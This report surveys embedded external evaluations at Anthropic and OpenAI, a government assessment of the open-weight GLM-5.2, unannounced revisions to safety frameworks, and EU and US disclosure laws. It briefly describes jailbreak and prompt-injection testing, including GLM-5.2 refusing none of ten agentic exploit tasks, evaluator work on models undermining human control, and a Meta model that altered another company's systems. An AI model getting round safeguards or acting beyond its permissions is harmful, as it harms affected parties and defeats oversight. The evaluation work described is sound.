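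In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six people involved have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

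By May 2026, METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, written answers and interviews with staff. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were not yet automating AI research to a dangerous degree. METR agreed with Anthropic because of evidence that readers of the report did not have, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

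In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 report that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

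The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was. An outsider could not have discovered this by testing Claude, because the evidence was in the company's records.

Readers still can't check most of METR's own reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic alone. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that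 METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September 2026. The programme that followed in November "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own task.

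| Assessor | Access | Choice of tests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four agreed questions about whether models undermine human control | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
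| Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | A review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with some of Transluce's tools | One report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction applies to internal-only models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

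Apollo faces a different limit, described in its announcement and quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe these limits as an essential part of the agreement.

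Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI instead presents it as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It may well do so, because that pledge is weaker than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Transluce was due to start only in early December, so it's too soon to judge how often OpenAI will use its powers.

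### Why companies limit access, and who pays

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. These are good reasons, and METR also considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for trade secrets. However, the company being examined decides what counts as sensitive. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but both are part of the company.

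Payment creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants work to established standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

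Little of this work checks the figures that most builders need. METR, Apollo and Transluce mainly study whether models might escape human control or speed up AI research. Accenture's work comes closer, since it includes tests of model safeguards and draws on the company's knowledge of how businesses use AI. But none of these organisations has announced that it will recheck figures such as how often GPT-6 Astra gives unsafe answers to teenagers.

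These arrangements also do not cover developers such as DeepSeek or Mistral. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

### What a government test added

Governments can test a model without its developer's permission if the weights are public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and reported no results on hacking, attacks on agents, or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, reported results on all three.

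CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request looked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it tools and asked it to develop exploits for real software flaws, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. A builder might have guessed that a Chinese open-weight model would refuse less, but not that it would stop refusing when it worked as an agent.

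In some of CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than a cautious builder might have assumed. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked the model through an email, document or calendar entry. Attacks that CAISI's software adapted to the model were more effective, though GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models tested.

CAISI also checked Z.ai's published claims and reproduced the company's scores on two public benchmarks. It was less convinced by Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In a private CAISI test, models had to rewrite software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks and Opus 4.8 passed 60.7%, and CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. One test can't disprove a broad claim about coding, but a private test is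 a useful check on public scores because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

The assessment came three weeks after the release, when nobody could withdraw the weights. The Trump administration has a separate voluntary review programme for AI models, but MacCarthy reported in August that it apparently excludes open-weight models. This is uncertain because little about the programme is public.

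MacCarthy disputes the usual defence of such an exclusion, which is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also strip safeguards from hosted models, for example by fine-tuning them, and that ordinary use of an open model carries risks too. He notes that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model that had altered another company's systems. It would be odd to review the hosted version but not the released weights, which nobody can withdraw. A review could also measure what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

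### Is the tested model the one people use?

Even an honest and thorough test may be of a different model from the one customers get. Evaluators often work on an early version. In 2025, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tried to reproduce the institute's findings on later versions itself. After release, a developer can change the model's weights, filters or standing instructions, or compress it to save money, without changing the product name. A customer who sees only the model's answers can't inspect any of this.

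Suppose an evaluator tests a hosted model before release and finds that it refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests. A customer later sends the same 100 requests, and the model refuses 90. Models can respond differently to the same request, so this difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests in each test, a fall from 95% to 90% would be very unlikely to be chance, but the customer still wouldn't know whether the company had changed the model, loosened a filter or rewritten an instruction.

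Open weights make some of this checking easier, because two people can confirm that they have the same file by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. A matching checksum doesn't prove that a hosting company is running that file. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran a compressed version that seemed to match the one Z.ai serves. It did not test Z.ai's own service or those of other hosts, and warned that these services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

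A builder can run a fixed set of test questions every week and investigate any large change in the results. Stronger proof would require an evaluator inside the model developer to compare the tested files and settings with those on the live servers, and to repeat the comparison after each update. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the final round of safety tests. Customers cannot confirm this themselves, but an evaluator with that access could.

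### Promises that change without notice

Companies also revise the rules they set for themselves. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines changes to safety frameworks, the standing policies in which developers explain how they will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve from 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. This produced 710 entries, each recording whether a single commitment was unchanged, stronger, weaker, moved elsewhere, gone or new.

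He then checked whether a reader would learn of each important change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Companies had published accounts for eight of the 12 pairs, and those eight revisions contained 392 important changes. By a strict standard, the companies failed to identify 64% of these changes in their accounts. That figure includes changes a company only hinted at, for example by mentioning that it had revised its security rules without saying how. The companies gave no hint of 30% of the changes.

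| Type of change | Number | Not clearly announced | No hint at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| New commitment | 151 | 62% | 27% |

Companies were clearer about commitments they had strengthened than about those they had weakened. They more often described weakened commitments in vague terms, but the last column shows that they did not hide these changes altogether much more often than they hid strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to mislead, since the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe what they have added.

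Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the important changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It dropped the doubling and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. METR could challenge Anthropic's August statement because the statement contained a number, but an evaluator would find it much harder to show that a company had crossed DeepMind's revised threshold.

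OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version of its safety document dropped this commitment and kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's list of 12 changes did not mention the removal. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version number, and two of those replacements made important changes.

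The exact percentages deserve some caution. Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the entries. Two other Claude models often disagreed with him about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but their rates for the sample they coded were within six percentage points of his. The result also depends on what counts as one change. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the document, the share without a clear announcement fell from 64% to 49%.

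Zhu left out model cards and system cards, so his figures don't show how often companies change those without notice. Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most revisions of its framework. In one such revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five important changes, but Anthropic's written summaries didn't identify two of them. Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, which contained 86 important changes. Zhu wants developers to list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The same remedy would work for model cards and system cards.

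### What a broken promise costs

Where no law applies, the main penalty is bad publicity. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades included a C+ overall for Anthropic and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the grades were already affecting discussions inside companies, citing the fact that five of the nine companies had answered the survey, when hardly any were interested at first. Their answering shows that those five care about the grades, but they include all four companies that had weakened their pledges.

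Mistral replied that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and anyone can examine. Open models are easier for outsiders to access, but examining one takes money and expertise, and Mistral's card for Medium 3.5 contains no safety results that outsiders could compare with their own. Companies that disclose more can therefore receive the most public criticism.

Evaluators can put pressure on developers by refusing to work under bad terms, or by publishing what a company would not let them see. Governments have more power, even without a law on safety documents. MacCarthy calls the US review "voluntary in name only" because companies that don't cooperate risk export controls or other intervention. Large customers can insist on contracts that require notice of changes to a hosted model and let them test it. A small firm is unlikely to get such terms, but it can switch to another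 model if the developer stops keeping its promises.

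## Which voluntary documents has the law made compulsory?

The EU now requires developers of general-purpose AI models to prepare documentation for the firms that build on them. California requires developers of the largest models to publish a report at release. Neither law requires a responsible use guide, and many open-weight models are not subject to the main duties.

| Law | Who must write | What, and for whom | Start | Highest penalty |
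|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, roughly those above 10²³ training operations | A technical file for regulators, information for downstream developers, a public summary of training content | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A public report at release and, from the larger companies, a public safety framework | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
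| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A public safety framework and incident reports to the state | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

An operation here is one arithmetic step in training, so each threshold measures how much computing a developer used.

### What EU developers must tell builders

The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires model developers to give downstream developers information that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, size, licence, input and output formats, the type and origin of its training data, and any acceptable use policy that applies. Alibaba's cards for its Qwen models did not mention an acceptable use policy, although many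 of those models probably qualify for an exemption.

The list does not include safety test results, so a developer could supply every item on it without reporting any. Developers put their evaluation results in the technical file, which regulators can request but builders cannot. A builder could still argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without knowing how often it fails.

The developer also doesn't have to publish this information, only make it available to firms that intend to build the model into their systems, and it can protect trade secrets. A builder may therefore learn more from a voluntary public model card than from the compulsory document.

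Developers that want a ready-made way to comply can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter covers both the technical file and the information for builders (European Commission, 2025). The chapter's Model Documentation Form marks which items go to regulators and which go to builders. Signatories also agree to answer builders' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

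Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both companies still have a duty to document their models.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change Article 53. It also rewrote the clause on codes of practice, removing the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission must still publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

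### The exemption for open models

A developer can skip the technical file and the information for builders if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

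OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU duties began. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations if each chip ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly its top speed for most training. Chips rarely run at top speed, so the true figure is probably lower. This estimate is below the EU threshold, so the model card for gpt-oss seems to be voluntary under EU law, and California's threshold is higher still. If so, neither law required OpenAI to test how dangerous an attacker could make the model, or to publish what it found.

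The exemption favours permissive licences. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat limits based on user numbers as incompatible with the exemption. A developer that drops such conditions, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer, may also be exempt from the duty to inform builders.

Because of the exemption, the builders who most need information are not guaranteed to get it. They need it most because they have the most safety work to do themselves. There is still a case for sparing hobbyists and researchers the paperwork.

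### When a builder becomes a model provider

A firm that changes a model substantially can become the provider of a new one, with its own duties. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a consultancy's summary, the Commission sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The three-person homework company would have to spend that much before it had to document anything as a model provider, and even then it would only have to document its own changes.

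Someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that. The threshold therefore covers large modifications even if they are harmless, and misses small ones that remove the safeguards.

### Advice that became law for finished products

Some of the advice in responsible use guides is now compulsory in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the maker of a chatbot has had to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

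On the same date, the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such images without significant technical modification. The maker of a general image generator can therefore no longer treat filters as optional, regardless of what its model's guide recommends.

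Stricter duties for high-risk uses, such as marking students' work, begin on 2 December 2027. A builder and its model supplier will then have to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The amended Act exempts suppliers of free open-source tools from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how OpenAI would reach a written agreement with a school-software firm that had simply downloaded gpt-oss.

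### Enforcement in the EU so far

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission has had since August, which include demanding documents, getting access to models for evaluation and requiring corrective measures. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

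Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

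*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims such as evaluation results.

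That would take more people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Builders can help, because the AI Office has opened a channel for downstream firms to complain about poor documentation. A small firm that could not afford to sue OpenAI or Google can use it to report a missing document.

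### What California requires at release

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part, though SB 53 does not require them to use any.

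A developer can include all this in a model card or system card, so a document like OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra can satisfy SB 53. Releasing the weights counts as deployment, and the law has no exemption for open models. The deadline is stricter than the companies' own promises were. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the threshold, a three-week wait for its model card would break the law today.

Most of what a builder wants from a card remains voluntary. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a biological attack. OpenAI could publish its assessment of such risks without saying how Astra treats teenagers or answers medical questions.

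The ban on false statements has a similar limit. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. An inflated score for medical knowledge would normally fall outside this ban, even if the developer knew it was wrong.

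Large developers must also publish their safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should expose some of the unannounced changes that Zhu found in company frameworks, although a company can still write a vague justification.

Only California's attorney general can seek the state's penalty of up to $1 million, and only from large developers. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $300 million. Bad publicity may worry such a company more than California's penalty does.

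### New York and the federal government

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. One important difference is that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, while California normally allows 15 days.

In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override many of them. The order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself, since that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a *Financial Times* report that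 Uuk summarises. A broad override therefore looks less likely in the next Congress, but a narrower federal law could still replace the states' disclosure rules.

### From voluntary to compulsory

| Document | Position | Where and for which models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible use guide | Still voluntary | Everywhere |
| Acceptable use policy | Voluntary to adopt | If a policy exists, EU developers must include it in the information for builders unless exempt |
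| Model card for an exempt open model | Still voluntary | Models such as gpt-oss |
| Model Documentation Form | Voluntary, but evidence of compliance | EU, for general-purpose models |
| Safety framework | Voluntary, but evidence of compliance | EU, for signatories with systemic-risk models |
| Safety framework | Compulsory | California, for large developers above 10²⁶ operations |
| Information for builders | Compulsory | EU, for general-purpose models that are not exempt |
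| Summary of training content | Compulsory | EU, for all general-purpose models |
| Transparency report | Compulsory | California, for models above 10²⁶ operations |

Chae and colleagues point out that the safety disclosures in both laws apply mainly to models above the upper thresholds, 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. A hosted model at 10²⁴ operations would still need documentation for EU builders, but an open model of the same size would need only the copyright policy and the training summary. Below 10²³, a developer would normally need none of these documents. OpenAI chose to write a detailed card for its child-safety classifier, but its competitors can continue to publish nothing.

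### Should the law regulate downstream developers directly?

Both laws focus on the companies that train models. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) ask whether that is enough when another firm can modify a model and, sometimes by accident, make it more capable or weaken its safeguards.

Direct regulation of downstream developers would let a regulator act against the firm that caused the problem. The regulator could require that firm to test the modified model for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations in many countries, and small developers may lack the access or information to run the tests. Rules designed for a large company could drive small developers out of the market.

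The original developers are easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they have more money. They could, for instance, limit what customers may change. But they cannot predict every modification, and they might forbid useful ones to protect themselves. If their precautions failed, the regulator might have no power over the firm that modified the model.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, combined with duties on original developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach makes sense for hosted models, whose developers can supervise fine-tuning, but it is weaker for open-weight models because the original developer can do almost nothing after release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel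 (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the EU's Code acknowledges this difficulty and emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Such warnings will not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

Narrow rules can reach such people without burdening everyone else. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill that would make it a crime to possess or supply AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. An honest firm with a homework app would have no forms to complete under such a rule. For other dangers, removing safeguards would be a better trigger than the EU's one-third threshold, though harder for regulators to measure than chip-hours.

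Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that duties to disclose information do not solve the problem of responsibility split among many companies. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, object to putting the whole burden on any one company. They would keep the regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, primarily responsible, and give its suppliers duties that match their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This approach resembles the Berkeley principle and has the same practical difficulties.

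### Can consumer law reach a misleading model card?

Laws against deceptive business claims probably apply to false statements in voluntary safety documents, at least in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce these laws, which have no compute threshold, so they could reach a false figure about bias or medical accuracy that SB 53 does not cover.

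The closest case concerns Pieces Technologies, a Texas company that sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them, which is much the same information a good model card would contain.

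The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without evidence.

Neither case involved a model card, and a developer could raise defenses that an advertiser could not. It might argue that the card's readers are experts who understand the limits of a benchmark, or that it gave the model away and warned of errors. These arguments would be weak if the developer had knowingly published a false result and businesses had relied on it.

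Regulators have a much harder time acting against a developer that publishes no safety results. They can pursue a misleading omission, but they usually need some claim that the missing fact would have changed. A company's lawyers could therefore reasonably see a detailed voluntary card as a greater legal risk than one with a single sentence warning that the model may make mistakes.
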